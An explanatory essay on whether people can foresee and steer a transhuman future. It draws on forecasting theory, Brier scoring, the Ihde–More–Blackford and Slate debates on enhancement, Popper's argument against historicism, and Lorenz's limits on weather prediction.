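# Whether humans can predict and steer a transhuman future

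## What predicting and steering a transhuman future would involve

Transhumanism is the view that people could, and should, use technology to go far beyond the present limits of the human body and mind. Its supporters hope to guide that change, and many who fear it hope to stop or limit it. Both hopes depend on people alive now being able to foresee enough to steer events, though transhumanists and their critics disagree over how much foresight the project needs.

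A transhuman is a person whom technology has altered well beyond the present human range. A posthuman is a being too different from present humans to count as human, whether it began as one or was created some other way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in an FAQ for the World Transhumanist Association, describes posthumans as beings whose basic capacities exceed ours so radically that they are "no longer unambiguously human". He treats the transhuman as intermediate between human and posthuman, as does Sorgner's *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?* The word "posthuman" does not imply that ordinary humans have died out.

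Neither "transhuman" nor "posthuman" has a sharp boundary. Bostrom concedes that "transhuman" is too vague to settle whether people who rely on modern medicine already qualify. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) sets a stricter test for "posthuman": having at least one general capacity (healthy lifespan, cognition or emotion) far above anything a living human could reach without new technology. A person still vigorous at 170 with an ordinary mind would pass, although under the looser definitions such a person sounds more like a transhuman. Nobody could score the forecast "there will be transhumans by 2060" without first agreeing on a threshold. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) describes the same problem with old predictions, including a 1964 prediction of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000.

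Five technologies recur in discussions of a transhuman future. Genetic alteration changes a person's DNA. Children can inherit changes made to sperm, eggs or early embryos, but not changes made to ordinary body cells. Life extension means slowing ageing, or replacing aged cells and tissues, so that people stay healthy much longer. Brain-computer links would join nerve tissue directly to machines. An uploaded mind would be a person's intellect running on a computer, perhaps after a scan detailed enough to capture the brain's connections and how each behaves. Superhuman AI, which Bostrom calls superintelligence, would radically outperform the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skill. It could produce posthumans with no transhuman stage in between.

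### Five separate tasks

Steering the future means acting now to make some kinds of future more likely than others. To do this, people must predict what the world will be like and what their own action would change, have the power to act, make the effect last, and judge correctly whether the effect is good.

A city official in 1900 who is planning transport for the year 2000 might correctly predict that motor vehicles will replace horses, but still not know whether a wide new avenue would relieve the old streets or draw in enough new traffic to clog them. Even if the official gets that right too, the council may refuse the money, or the land may lie in the next town. If the avenue is built, a later council can narrow it or run a market down the middle. And if it survives to 2000 and carries the traffic the official foresaw, the official may still have misjudged its value, having counted the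 end of horse dung as the great gain without considering exhaust fumes or the neighbourhood that the road cut in two.

People can also shape the future for the better without predicting it. A colleague who expects people to travel by horse forever might keep a broad strip of land clear for a bridle path, and a century later that strip might be the only place left for a tramway. The colleague would have helped the city by luck, and such luck is one reason why a good outcome is weak evidence that anybody steered towards it.

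The gap between foreseeing the world and foreseeing one's own effect on it has a precise form. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, illustrate it with two decisions about rain. One policymaker sees clouds and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Another faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance. The umbrella needs only a forecast. The dance needs an answer to a different question, whether dancing causes rain. In their notation a person chooses an action X₀, the world delivers an outcome Y, and the payoff π depends on both. A little more of the action changes the payoff by

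dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the action's direct payoff. This payoff depends on the outcome (an umbrella is useless in sunshine), so calculating it requires a prediction of Y. The factor ∂Y/∂X₀ is how much the action changes the outcome, and estimating it requires causal knowledge. This factor is zero for an umbrella, which has no effect on the weather. A rain dance has no direct payoff, so its value depends entirely on whether it causes rain. A pension fund that sets money aside in case its members live to 120 needs a prediction, like someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. But if a government wants to control whether its citizens live to 120, its problem is like the rain dance. It needs to know what would change lifespans, and even an excellent forecast of them would not supply that knowledge.

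*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) splits the value of any feature of the world in a related way. Significance is the feature's average value per unit of time, and persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is how much of that value would be missing without a particular agent's choice. Suppose a medical treatment does ten units of good a year for fifty years, or 500 units in all. If a rival would have introduced it ten years later anyway, and it would have gone out of use on the same date, the person who introduced it first added only 100 units. The same kind of discount applies to anyone who develops, or bans, an enhancement that others are also working on.

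The word "we" makes it easy to overestimate the power to steer the future. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote that we shall soon have greater powers to transform "ourselves and our successors". Humanity as a whole may well acquire such powers, but a single government, company or movement will not necessarily hold enough of them to choose the result, and those who hold a share may not agree.

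It may be harder to judge whether the result is good with posthumans than with avenues. Bostrom's 2008 essay separates the question of whether a posthuman life would be good to live from the question of whether it would be good for a present human to become the being that lives it. Bostrom answers yes to both for some possible posthuman lives but grants that others would be wretched, so creating posthumans would not by itself show that the steering had gone well. Humans may also be unable to make the comparison at all. Chimpanzees cannot grasp human ambitions or philosophies, and Bostrom allows in *Transhumanist Values* that humans may be just as badly placed to understand a radically enhanced person's concerns, in which case people could bring about exactly the future they intended and be wrong about its worth.

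### Precise control, coarse steering and conditional forecasts

Precise long-run control means bringing about an outcome specified in some detail, generations or more ahead. Coarse steering means shifting the odds between broad kinds of outcome. For the official of 1900, precise control would mean deciding the street plan of 2000 down to its junctions, and coarse steering would mean making it more likely that the city still had room for some kind of public transport.

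*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) sorts humanity's possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, a plateau, and posthumanity. A person could try to make extinction less likely without any view on what posthumans would wear, believe or build. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that speculation about the detailed features of a posthuman world was "likely to fail". Evidence that nobody can foresee such details counts heavily against precise control, but it may not count against coarse steering, such as reducing the risk of extinction.

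According to Bostrom, predictability is a matter of degree, and ruling out even one scenario is some foresight. The future also does not always get harder to predict the further ahead we look. We may not know where a traveller will be one hour into her journey, but we can be fairly sure that she will have arrived after five. Bostrom also suspects that it is easier to foresee what technology will eventually make possible than how people will use it, because use depends on laws, individual choices, chance and the order in which inventions arrive.

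But an outcome that is easy to predict can be hard to change. If several paths lead to it, blocking one only delays it. Bostrom conjectures in his essay that as long as research continues, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, whichever projects get funding in the meantime. If he is right, forecasters can predict much about which capabilities will exist, but campaigners can do little to prevent any of them permanently. People could still influence when they obtain these capabilities and how they use them.

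Steering also requires conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if someone takes a given action. A person deciding whether to act needs at least two, one for acting and one for not acting. Suppose an adviser puts the chance of human extinction this century at 10% without a certain treaty and 9% with it. The case for the treaty rests entirely on that one-point difference. But history runs only once, and survival would be about equally likely under either number, so it would barely test the adviser's estimate of the difference. Researchers can test a drug by comparing many treated patients with many untreated ones, but nobody can compare this century with the treaty to the same century without it.

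### How to score a forecast

A base rate is how often a given kind of event happens in a set of comparable cases. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives an example in which a forecaster states the chance of rain on ten occasions and it rains on three. A forecaster who can't tell which occasions are more likely to be rainy does best to say 30% every time. Few people would dispute using past weather records to forecast rain, but it is far from clear which cases are comparable to the first uploaded mind. Past medical inventions would give one base rate and past promises about thinking machines another, and someone could object that nothing comparable has ever happened.

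Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If forecasts are well calibrated, events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. In Kolassa's worked example of 64 forecasts, nine of the twelve events given a 75% chance happened, which is perfect calibration. But two of the eight events given a 0% chance also happened, which is a serious error because a 0% chance means an event is impossible.

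The Brier score puts a number on each forecast. Take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. The average over many forecasts is the forecaster's score, and lower is better. Someone who says 90% each time and is right nine times in ten averages 0.09. Someone who says 50% about everything scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's original formula adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, which doubles every figure and makes 2 the worst possible score instead of 1.)

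Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule, where lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes that rain is 70% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 plus 0.3 × 0.49). Rounding up to certainty raises the expected score to 0.30. Brier remarked that a forecaster who tries to beat the system with unjustified zeros and ones "is fooling nobody but himself".

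Scores on different subjects are hard to compare. If a disaster strikes in one year out of a hundred, a person who says 1% every year will average about 0.01, an excellent score, without having foreseen anything. Calibration has the same weakness, since, as Muehlhauser points out, anyone can be well calibrated about a fair coin. Skill shows in how far a forecaster beats a simple method, such as always giving the base rate. The 64 forecasts in Kolassa's example score 0.199, while giving the overall frequency of 47% every time would have scored 0.249. Brier's rain forecaster beat the base rate by a much wider margin, scoring 0.19 on the doubled scale, where a constant 30% would have scored 0.42.

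### What each kind of evidence can bear on

Scored forecasts are most relevant to whether people can foresee the state of the world. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) could check forecasts that reached up to 25 years ahead because they had been made in 1988 and 1997. Such records are rare, and they provide less independent evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because one large event can make hundreds of predictions wrong at once. The research organisation Rethink Priorities observes this of forecasts made in 2015 and the pandemic that followed. Most of the recorded forecasts are also ordinary forecasts of what will happen, so a good record would not show whether the same people could predict what their own actions would change.

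Expert probabilities for future events are a different kind of evidence. They show what informed people believe and how widely they disagree. How much to trust them depends on how accurate similar past forecasts have been.

The theory of prediction can identify limits that no amount of skill would remove, provided that human society is the kind of system the theory describes. Philosophical argument can identify some of these limits too, and it is the main evidence on whether anyone could judge a posthuman outcome correctly, which cannot be determined from forecasting records.

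The natural evidence for the effects of deliberate action is the history of what reformers, regulators and inventors set out to do and what followed. This history is evidence about power as well as foresight, because some plans fail when the planners lack authority and others are carried out but produce unintended results. But historians write more about spectacular failures than about measures that quietly worked, and every judgment of a past intervention relies on a guess about what would have happened without it.

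Studies of how long institutions last are relevant to whether an effect can endure. The extreme case is lock-in, in which nothing is likely to displace a value, institution or ruler for a very long time. An organisation's age is an imperfect measure of how long its founders' influence lasts, since it can keep its name for centuries after dropping their aims.

Researchers use formal models to work out what follows from assumptions about all these matters. For example, if they assume a yearly chance that some later event wipes out an action's effect, they can calculate how much of the effect to expect after a thousand years. If that chance is one in a thousand, about 37% of the expected effect remains; if it is one in a hundred, almost none does. The arithmetic is certain, but they have to estimate the yearly chance from history or judgment.

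## The argument between transhumanists and their critics over foresight

In 2008 *The Global Spiral*, an online magazine of the Metanexus Institute, published a group of critical essays on transhumanism, and several transhumanists and sympathisers wrote replies. Foresight was a central issue in the exchange over *Of Which Human Are We Post?*, by the American philosopher of technology Don Ihde. Ihde modelled his essay on Francis Bacon's 1620 warning against four "idols", habits of thought that mislead inquirers. His own four are paradise, intelligent design, the cyborg and prediction. After almost forty years of thinking about technologies, he expects them to have effects that their designers neither wanted nor foresaw, and he thinks that enthusiasts for the posthuman disregard this. He does not object that enhancement is unnatural or that humans have no right to attempt it.

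### Ihde's case against foresight

Ihde borrows the creationist term "intelligent design" to describe people's inflated view of their own ability to design. His main example is flight. Leonardo da Vinci drew a screw-shaped flying machine and winged craft modelled on birds. He had noticed the curve of a bird's wing, which helps to produce lift, but none of his machines could have flown. A modern designer built a working glider based on Leonardo's designs, but Ihde found in it a series of changes that Leonardo knew nothing about. The Wright brothers succeeded in 1903 after abandoning the bird as a model. They combined light, strong materials and controls for fixed wings with a small petrol engine and a propeller. In 1979 a trained cyclist pedalled an aircraft, the *Gossamer Albatross*, across the English Channel, though only in ideal conditions. Ihde uses the sociologist Andrew Pickering's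 phrase "dance of agency" for this kind of development, in which inventors try something, run into the limits of their materials, adjust, and often end up with a result nobody planned.

The history of flight is weaker evidence against transhumanism than Ihde suggests. People who dreamed of flying were right that humans would do it, though wrong about how. This is roughly what one would expect if people can foresee broad capabilities but not designs. However, Ihde chose an example that was already known to have come true. No one has made a potion that restores youth, although people have wanted one for at least as long as they have wanted wings.

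Under the "idol of prediction", Ihde lists forecasts that now look foolish. In 1895 Lord Kelvin declared heavier-than-air flying machines impossible, and in 1977 the computer executive Ken Olsen saw no reason for anyone to want a computer at home. Others promised almost free nuclear electricity and an atomic car that would run for 500,000 miles without refuelling. Enthusiasts recommended white lead paint and asbestos for the home. Ihde also cites Edward Tenner's book *Why Things Bite Back* on home burglar alarms, which generated 157,000 calls to the police, only 3,000 of them genuine. The alarms kept the equivalent of 58 officers busy full time.

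These mistakes are of different kinds. Kelvin and Olsen underestimated a technology, so their errors should warn people who are sure that nobody will ever upload a mind as much as people who are sure that somebody will. The people who promised the atomic car expected a machine that was never built. The lead paint, the asbestos and the alarms did roughly what their makers said, but caused trouble through effects that buyers had not considered. These last cases are the most worrying for anyone who hopes to steer the future, because they show people failing to foresee the effects of their own actions. However, Ihde says that he picked most of his examples for their irony, so they cannot show how often forecasters are wrong.

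Ihde cites a survey, reported by the historian David Nye, of 1,500 predictions about technology made between 1890 and 1940. Fewer than a third came true. When critics told Ihde that these were pretty good odds, he answered that they were worse than the 50% odds of a coin toss.

Max More, who named and helped to found modern transhumanism, answered Ihde in *True Transhumanism*, another Metanexus essay. He rightly points out that a technology, unlike a coin toss, can turn out in innumerable ways. If there were ten equally likely outcomes, guessing would succeed 10% of the time, so a forecaster who was right a third of the time would show considerable skill. But this point does not show that the forecasters had any skill. We cannot tell how often guessing would have succeeded without knowing how specific each prediction was, because a vague one ("people will travel faster") is almost certain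 to come true.

Ihde's complaint still holds in part. The forecasters may have known far more than someone tossing a coin, but their readers would still have done better to treat each prediction as a toss-up than to trust it. Suppose that exactly a third of the predictions came true, which is a little generous. A reader who took every one as certain would have a Brier score of about 0.67, where lower is better. A reader who knew nothing and said 50% each time would score 0.25, and one who said 33% each time would score 0.22. The survey also covered only whether inventions appeared. As Ihde notes, it left out how people would use them and what the side effects would be, which is what a person trying to steer the future most needs to know.

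### Whether people can shape the future without predicting it

More's broader reply is that few transhumanists hold the view Ihde attacks. He says transhumanism is about "trying to shape fundamentally better futures, not predicting specific futures". In his view, people think about the future to prepare for several possibilities, reduce side effects and build organisations that can cope with surprises. He adds that total scepticism about forecasting is untenable, because a total sceptic would never cross a road or save money.

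He supports this with a scale of uncertainty taken from the business writer Hugh Courtney. If only one outcome is possible, a company can calculate net present value, which is what future payments are worth today. If there are a few distinct possible futures, it can use game theory, scenario planning, or decision trees that put a price on being able to change course later. If there is a continuous range of futures, it needs models of how the parts of a system affect one another. If the possibilities have no known bounds, it can only look for analogies and choose strategies that would work whatever happens.

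Most of these methods help only if the planner can say what would follow from each available choice. Anyone using a decision tree must estimate what would follow each action. Scenario planning doesn't require probabilities, but anyone who uses it to choose a policy has to say how that policy would fare in each scenario. Even someone who chooses a resilient strategy is predicting that it would survive a wide range of shocks. More has shown that planners can manage without "impossibly accurate pinpoint predictions", but not that they can manage without conditional forecasts.

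A conditional forecast can be very modest, though. Suppose that someone prefers action A to action B because A makes some good outcome G more likely. This person needs to believe only that

P(G | A) > P(G | B)

where each probability describes what would happen if the person took that action. Neither number has to be known. A donor to research on ageing need not predict which treatment will work, or when, or how many years it will add. The donor must believe that more research makes longer healthy lives more likely than less research does, and this is a plausible belief. It becomes much harder to defend if G stands for "a better world, all things considered", because the donor must then also weigh what long lives would do to families, pensions, and the careers of dictators.

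More also treats preparing for the future and shaping it as the same activity. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the difference with a person who carries an umbrella in case it rains and one who dances to make it rain. Good scenario planning might prepare a society well for posthumans without giving it any power over what sort of posthumans arrive. People crossing a road do make a conditional forecast, but they have crossed roads thousands of times and learn of their mistakes at once. Saving for old age is a closer comparison, but savers can still look at what happened to millions of earlier savers. Nobody has that kind of record for radical enhancement.

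Elsewhere in the essay, More relies on prediction more than his slogan suggests. He says that the forecasts of specific technological trends by Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, have "turned out rather well so far", but he gives no scores. Ihde credits Kurzweil with one successful forecast, about the part communication networks would play in the Soviet collapse, and calls that success almost accidental. More's main complaint about his colleagues is that they think too much about technology and too little about economics, politics and psychology. If he is right, they are better at forecasting what machines will be able to do than what people will do with them.

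More knows that this second kind of forecast is hard. He admires the idea of spontaneous order, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, in which useful arrangements emerge from many people's separate choices without anyone planning them. He observes that the physicists who first used the World Wide Web had no idea what would soon grow out of it. He therefore distrusts attempts to impose a technological blueprint on society, and wants individuals to be free to alter their own bodies by their own standards. This position is coherent and requires much less foresight than central planning would. But it still depends on a broad conditional forecast that people who are free to enhance themselves will, on the whole, produce a better future than people who are not. More's proactionary principle, his rule for weighing the risks of a new technology against what would be lost by restricting it,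 relies on the same kind of judgment.

### Blackford's reply

The Australian philosopher Russell Blackford concedes more to Ihde than More does. In a first response, published in June 2008 on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism, he reduced Ihde's essay to four points: technological advances involve trade-offs; they happen in unexpected ways and find unexpected uses; implants are imperfect and wear out; and predictions about future technologies and their place in social life are unreliable. Blackford accepts all four as useful generalisations from experience. In a later Metanexus essay, *Trite Truths About Technology*, he calls them trite and supposes that most transhumanists don't state them because they are so obvious.

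He denies that anyone should therefore abandon or forbid the development of enhancements. People could not match the grace of birds, he says, but that was no reason to give up on powered flight. He thinks Ihde's points give us reason, at most, to distrust very specific predictions, especially those with short timelines.

Blackford is right that, logically, being unable to predict what a technology will do does not entail that we should forbid it. A person who wants a ban needs another reason, such as evidence that the likely harms exceed the likely benefits. But unpredictability does not entail that people should go ahead, either. Blackford describes the essential idea of transhumanism as the claim that, within limits that still need investigation, it is *desirable* to use technology to enhance human capacities. Whether enhancement is desirable depends on its results, so a person who doubts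 forecasts about it should be less confident about the benefits as well as the harms.

The comparison with flight also has limits. Early aviators who misjudged a design mostly endangered themselves, and the next inventor could learn from the wreck. Some enhancements are similar, since an adult who tries a new hearing implant can usually have it removed if it disappoints. But if parents alter their children's genes in ways that grandchildren will inherit, or if a company builds an AI that outclasses every human, others may not be able to learn from the mistake in time. The success of the aeroplane also shows only that inventors could build it without foreseeing its design, not that anyone knew beforehand whether the world would be better for having it.

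Blackford is defending permission, and a person can permit something without steering it. He leaves open whether people should try to speed up the transition, slow it down or direct its course. He also denies that transhumanists must believe in inevitable progress, a belief the Lutheran theologian Ted Peters had attributed to them. He argues that they can expect the future to differ greatly from the present and still worry that it will be worse. All of this could be true even if nobody can influence which posthuman future comes about.

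### Three levels of technology

Brad Allenby, an engineer and ethicist at Arizona State University, takes the difficulty much further than Ihde does. *The Techno-Human Condition* (2011), which he wrote with the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz, distinguishes three levels at which people can consider a technology. At Level I it is a tool that does a job, as an airliner carries a passenger between cities. At Level II it is part of a larger system. The airliner needs airports, air traffic control, ticketing and security checks, and problems with these can strand passengers even when every aircraft works. At Level III the technology is part of a constantly changing whole made up of people, the things they have built and the natural world. It has effects that nobody planned and few people notice at first. Cheap flights, for example, have changed where people work, how diseases spread and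 what is in the atmosphere.

Allenby applied this scheme to human enhancement in a debate that the online magazine Slate ran over a week in September 2011. His entry *It's Impossible To Predict Whether a Technology Will Be a "Good" or "Bad" Thing* grants that people generally know a technology's immediate, Level I effects, and that these are good for a substantial number of users, since otherwise nobody would bother to introduce it. He thinks people probably cannot know its social, economic and cultural effects beforehand, because the systems concerned are complex and keep adapting. Railways, for example, moved people and goods but also destroyed a rural way of life and much of the ecology of the American Midwest. Allenby doubts that anyone can say rigorously whether that was good or bad.

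The levels help to explain why we can learn so little about what an enhancement will do to a society from evidence that it works. A trial could show that a pill improves memory, but not what happens once most job applicants take it. Allenby roughly sketches such effects himself, saying that he is still normal if one other person enhances, can still compete if a quarter of people do, and has become "the new subnormal" at three quarters. His sketch is a reasonable forecast about the wider social system, so the boundary between Level I and the levels above it cannot be the boundary between what people can and can't foresee.

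### The Slate debate

Kyle Munkittrick, who wrote a blog on bioethics and popular culture, opened the debate by asking readers to assume that genetic engineering, cybernetic augmentation and a cure for ageing will all be possible within 50, 100 or 200 years. He then asked whether people would want to use them, and whether they should. Reason's *Debating Extreme Human Enhancement Over at Slate Magazine* quotes his answer as "Yes, absolutely", because humans want to become better than their bodies and genes now allow. Allenby replied that one could offer people enhancements and see what they do, but that this would ignore how each person's choice affects everyone else. Someone might want a memory pill only because the other applicants have taken it, and might prefer a world in which no one did.

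The third participant, the philosopher Nicholas Agar, had argued in *Humanity's End* that people should reject radical enhancement, which would take them far beyond present human capacities. He worried that Allenby was assuming it was already too late to choose. Allenby answers "yes and no". He says that anyone who wanted humans to avoid technological enhancement altogether would have had to act when an ape first used a bone as a weapon. But he regards "too late" as a value judgment and claims only to be describing how things are. This doesn't quite meet Agar's concern. The fact that humans have always used tools doesn't mean they can no longer refuse one class of them, just as a long history of warfare did not settle whether armies would use poison gas.

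Allenby's best-known example is Gottlieb Daimler, who was working on a new engine in 1885 and surely did not worry that it would contribute to climate change or entangle the world in the politics of Middle Eastern oil. Allenby concludes that all claims about the wider effects of enhancement are speculative, whether hopeful or fearful. He considers imagining such effects a useful exercise, but calls it a "category mistake" to treat an imagined future as real and base present policy on it. He cites environmental groups that had recently demanded a ban on nanotechnology because of frightening scenarios, even though nearly all electronics already contained parts small enough to count as nanotechnology.

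Daimler's ignorance is good evidence about inventors at the beginning of a technology, but weaker evidence about everyone who comes after. A transport minister in 1965 knew a great deal about cars that Daimler did not, and could still influence how cities grew, though by then millions of people had arranged their lives around driving. Perfect foresight would not have given Daimler much power either. Karl Benz was building a motor car at the same time, so if Daimler had foreseen global warming and closed his workshop, the world would probably have had cars anyway.

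Allenby finds that most discussions of enhancement assume that people can control how these technologies develop, and that they know enough to do so rationally, ethically and responsibly. He thinks that both assumptions are, at best, "whistling in the dark". He disputes the first by citing several restrictions that he believes failed, from limits on stem cell research to bans on gunpowder, and by observing that a treatment that cures a sick person can often enhance a healthy one. He also sees no reason to expect other cultures to follow if America and Europe gave up an enhancement for ethical reasons. The chapter *Transcendent Conformity* also denies that humans, and individuals especially, have much power to direct the process, but on the grounds that competition under advanced capitalism confines enhancement to its own narrow aims. If this is correct, people might find it fairly easy to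 predict how enhancement will develop and still very hard to change it, whereas Allenby thinks that they can do neither.

### Temporal imperialism

Allenby also objects on moral grounds. People readily condemn a country that imposes its culture on another, he says, but they can also impose their values on later generations, which he calls "temporal imperialism". He imagines someone in the early Enlightenment who believes medicine is an atheist plot and gains the power to stop it, so that everybody goes on dying at 30 or 35. He also imagines a world that had permanently adopted the old distinction between "people" and "barbarians". He argues that we can treat our ethics as fixed over a few years, but that over much longer periods it is dangerous hubris to restrict what later people may become before they can speak for themselves. He insists this is a plea for humility, not relativism.

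A reviewer of Agar's later book *Truly Human Enhancement* makes a similar point against him. Segregationists in the American South sincerely saw racial integration as chaos that threatened their deepest values, and the reviewer wonders whether Agar's fear of radical enhancement is comparable.

These examples are persuasive because readers already believe that medicine and racial equality were improvements. They show that people have sometimes been wrong to resist changes in values, but people have also been right to resist others. The readers who judge the segregationists are themselves human. If humans are as badly placed to understand posthuman concerns as Bostrom fears, neither Agar nor the reviewer can appeal to the verdict of later generations, because nobody alive today knows what that verdict would be or whether it would deserve respect.

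The charge of temporal imperialism also applies to people who develop enhancements. Parents who choose their child's temperament, or engineers who choose the goals of an artificial mind, may shape the values of later beings far more thoroughly than any ban could. Those beings will have no more say than people who grow up under a ban.

This warning also conflicts somewhat with Allenby's doubts about control. If nobody can direct a technology's path, nobody can fix the future according to present values, and the would-be imperialist is harmless. The warning matters only if people have at least some power over the long run. Allenby could reply that failed attempts also do damage, and he does think that a society that renounces an enhancement may weaken itself while its rivals go ahead. But that claim is a conditional forecast about the wide social effects that he says nobody can know.

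### Whether Allenby's argument proves too much

Allenby says that we don't have "the faintest clue" what the systemic effects of enhancement will be, and that arguing for specific action now on the basis of hypothetical dangers or benefits therefore goes too far. Taken literally, this undermines the case for inaction just as much. A government that declines to regulate a memory drug has also made a choice, and that choice will have institutional and cultural effects over the next century. If no one can know anything about the effects of either regulating or not regulating, ignorance is no reason to prefer one to the other.

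One argument for inaction is that humans have thousands of years' experience of living without radical enhancement and none of living with it. This has some force for an individual, since a person who refuses a new implant has a fair idea of what life without it is like. It is weaker for a whole society, because refusing to act does not keep everything else as it was. If other countries adopt the implant, the society that refuses will be in a world that nobody has experienced either.

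Allenby recommends that people become much better at perceiving and speculating about complex systems, so that institutions can adapt as events unfold, though he doubts that they will. In a 2015 talk, *An Adaptive Ethic of Human Enhancement*, he described the human being as "a design space". His advice is sensible, but it assumes that adaptable institutions will cope better than rigid ones, and he could not know even that if the strongest version of his argument were true.

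A weaker and more believable version is that people cannot foresee the systemic effects of enhancement in any detail, and are often unsure whether a given effect will be good or bad, but know more about some things than others. On this version, it is still a mistake to treat a scenario as settled fact, as the campaigners against nanotechnology seem to have done, but it can be reasonable to give the scenario a probability. A precaution can be worthwhile even when the harm will probably never occur, which is why homeowners insure against fire. Suppose a new enhancement has a 5% chance of causing harm worth 100 units, and a testing programme costing 1 unit would halve that chance. The programme would prevent 2.5 units of expected harm, which is more than it costs.

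That result depends on the conditional forecast that testing would halve the risk. If the programme cut the risk by only a tenth, it would prevent half a unit of expected harm, which is half its cost.

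## Theoretical limits on prediction

Allenby bases his doubts about foresight on historical examples and the general complexity of societies. Other writers have tried to show more exactly where prediction must fail, and their arguments also help identify what people can still foresee.

### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued against historicism, his name for the belief that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to predict its next stages. Marxism was his chief target. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he claimed to have refuted this belief "for strictly logical reasons". *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog essay on the book, outlines his argument. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow. Therefore,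 nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second premise is the least obvious. Suppose a biologist claims to know scientifically that researchers in 2050 will discover the cause of ageing, and describes that cause. To support her claim she would need the evidence for the discovery, but if she had that evidence, she would already have made the discovery herself. A cleverer observer might work out what she is going to discover, but could not anticipate its own discoveries. Popper applied the argument to calculating machines as well as scientists, so it should also apply to superhuman minds.

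People can often predict that they will learn something without knowing what it is. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its planners expected to have the sequence of human DNA within fifteen years, and they announced its completion in 2003. They could forecast this because laboratories already knew how to sequence DNA and mainly needed to do much more of it, faster. Nobody knows what steps remain before people can slow ageing, so a predicted date for that is much less reliable, though it is logically possible to foresee that it will happen. People cannot foresee the content of the discovery, which may matter a great deal. A cheap injection given once would affect pensions and politics differently from a monthly treatment that only the rich could afford.

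Popper's conclusion is also broader than his premises allow, because new knowledge does not affect every part of history equally. For example, everyone who is over 40 in 2070 will have been born before 2030, unless people learn to copy adults. If two groups of posthumans settle ten light years apart, a question and its reply will take at least twenty years to travel between them, unless present physics is badly wrong. Popper thought that scientific laws let people rule out some events but not narrow the possibilities to one.

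Trends are a less secure basis for prediction than physical limits. Popper insisted that a trend is not a law, since it lasts only as long as the conditions that sustain it. Life expectancy has risen in many countries for over a century, but anyone who extends the trend to 2100 assumes that researchers will keep making discoveries and governments will keep paying for health care. An article in Mises Wire mentions an objection that Marx described tendencies and never claimed they were inevitable. A transhumanist who extrapolates from trends could say the same, but would then have to state the conditions under which the trend continues.

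Popper accepted that economists can test a theory by predicting what will happen under given conditions. His argument is therefore a serious objection to a timetable for the posthuman future, but a much weaker one to the claim that research on ageing makes longer lives more likely.

### Chaos and the forecast horizon

Forecasters who knew every relevant law could still fail because they could not measure the present exactly. Two nearly identical states of the atmosphere eventually develop into very different weather. In *Climatic Predictability* (1975), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz reported that most studies found that small errors double every two to four days.

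If an initial error e₀ doubles every d days, it will have grown to e₀ × 2^(t/d) after t days. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches E, the largest error that its user can tolerate. Solving for the time gives the forecast horizon:

horizon = d × log₂(E/e₀)

Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days and that the initial error is one thousandth of the largest tolerable error. An error takes about ten doublings to grow a thousandfold, so the forecast horizon is about 20 days. If meteorologists make their measurements a thousand times more accurate, they extend the horizon by only about 20 days.

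The formula works only while errors are fairly small. Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, used forecasts that a European weather centre had made for 100 days in the winter of 1980–81. He compared forecasts made on different days for the same date and measured how quickly they diverged. The smallest differences took about 3.5 days to double, and he calculated that tiny ones would take about 2.5 days. The growth slowed as the forecasts lost all resemblance to each other, because by then they were no better than random guesses.

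The formula also overstates how much better instruments would help. Errors in small features such as thunderstorms can double in hours or minutes, and they spread to larger weather systems. Lorenz reported that even with perfect observations of the large systems, uncertainty about the small ones would after about a day produce errors in the large ones comparable to those caused by imperfect observation. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, he had proposed that prediction has a finite range wherever errors spread from small scales to large ones and double faster at smaller scales.

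Suppose, for example, that forecasters who can see only the largest weather systems get eight days of useful forecasts. Seeing systems half as large adds four days, and each further halving adds half as much time as the one before. The total is 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + …, which never exceeds 16 days, however detailed the observations become. *The real butterfly effect* argues that Lorenz used the phrase "butterfly effect" for this absolute limit, not for ordinary sensitivity to small errors.

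Many meteorologists put the limit for forecasting daily weather at about two weeks. WeatherNation's *Predictability Limit* reports research led by Penn State, which found that forecasts were reliable for nine or ten days and that new technology might add four or five more.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, dispute the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to produce forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they repeatedly adjusted the recorded starting state of the atmosphere to bring the forecast closer to what happened. This reduced the error at ten days by an average of 86%, and in a smaller set of cases the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days. But they needed to know the later weather to make these adjustments, so nobody could have produced these forecasts at the time.

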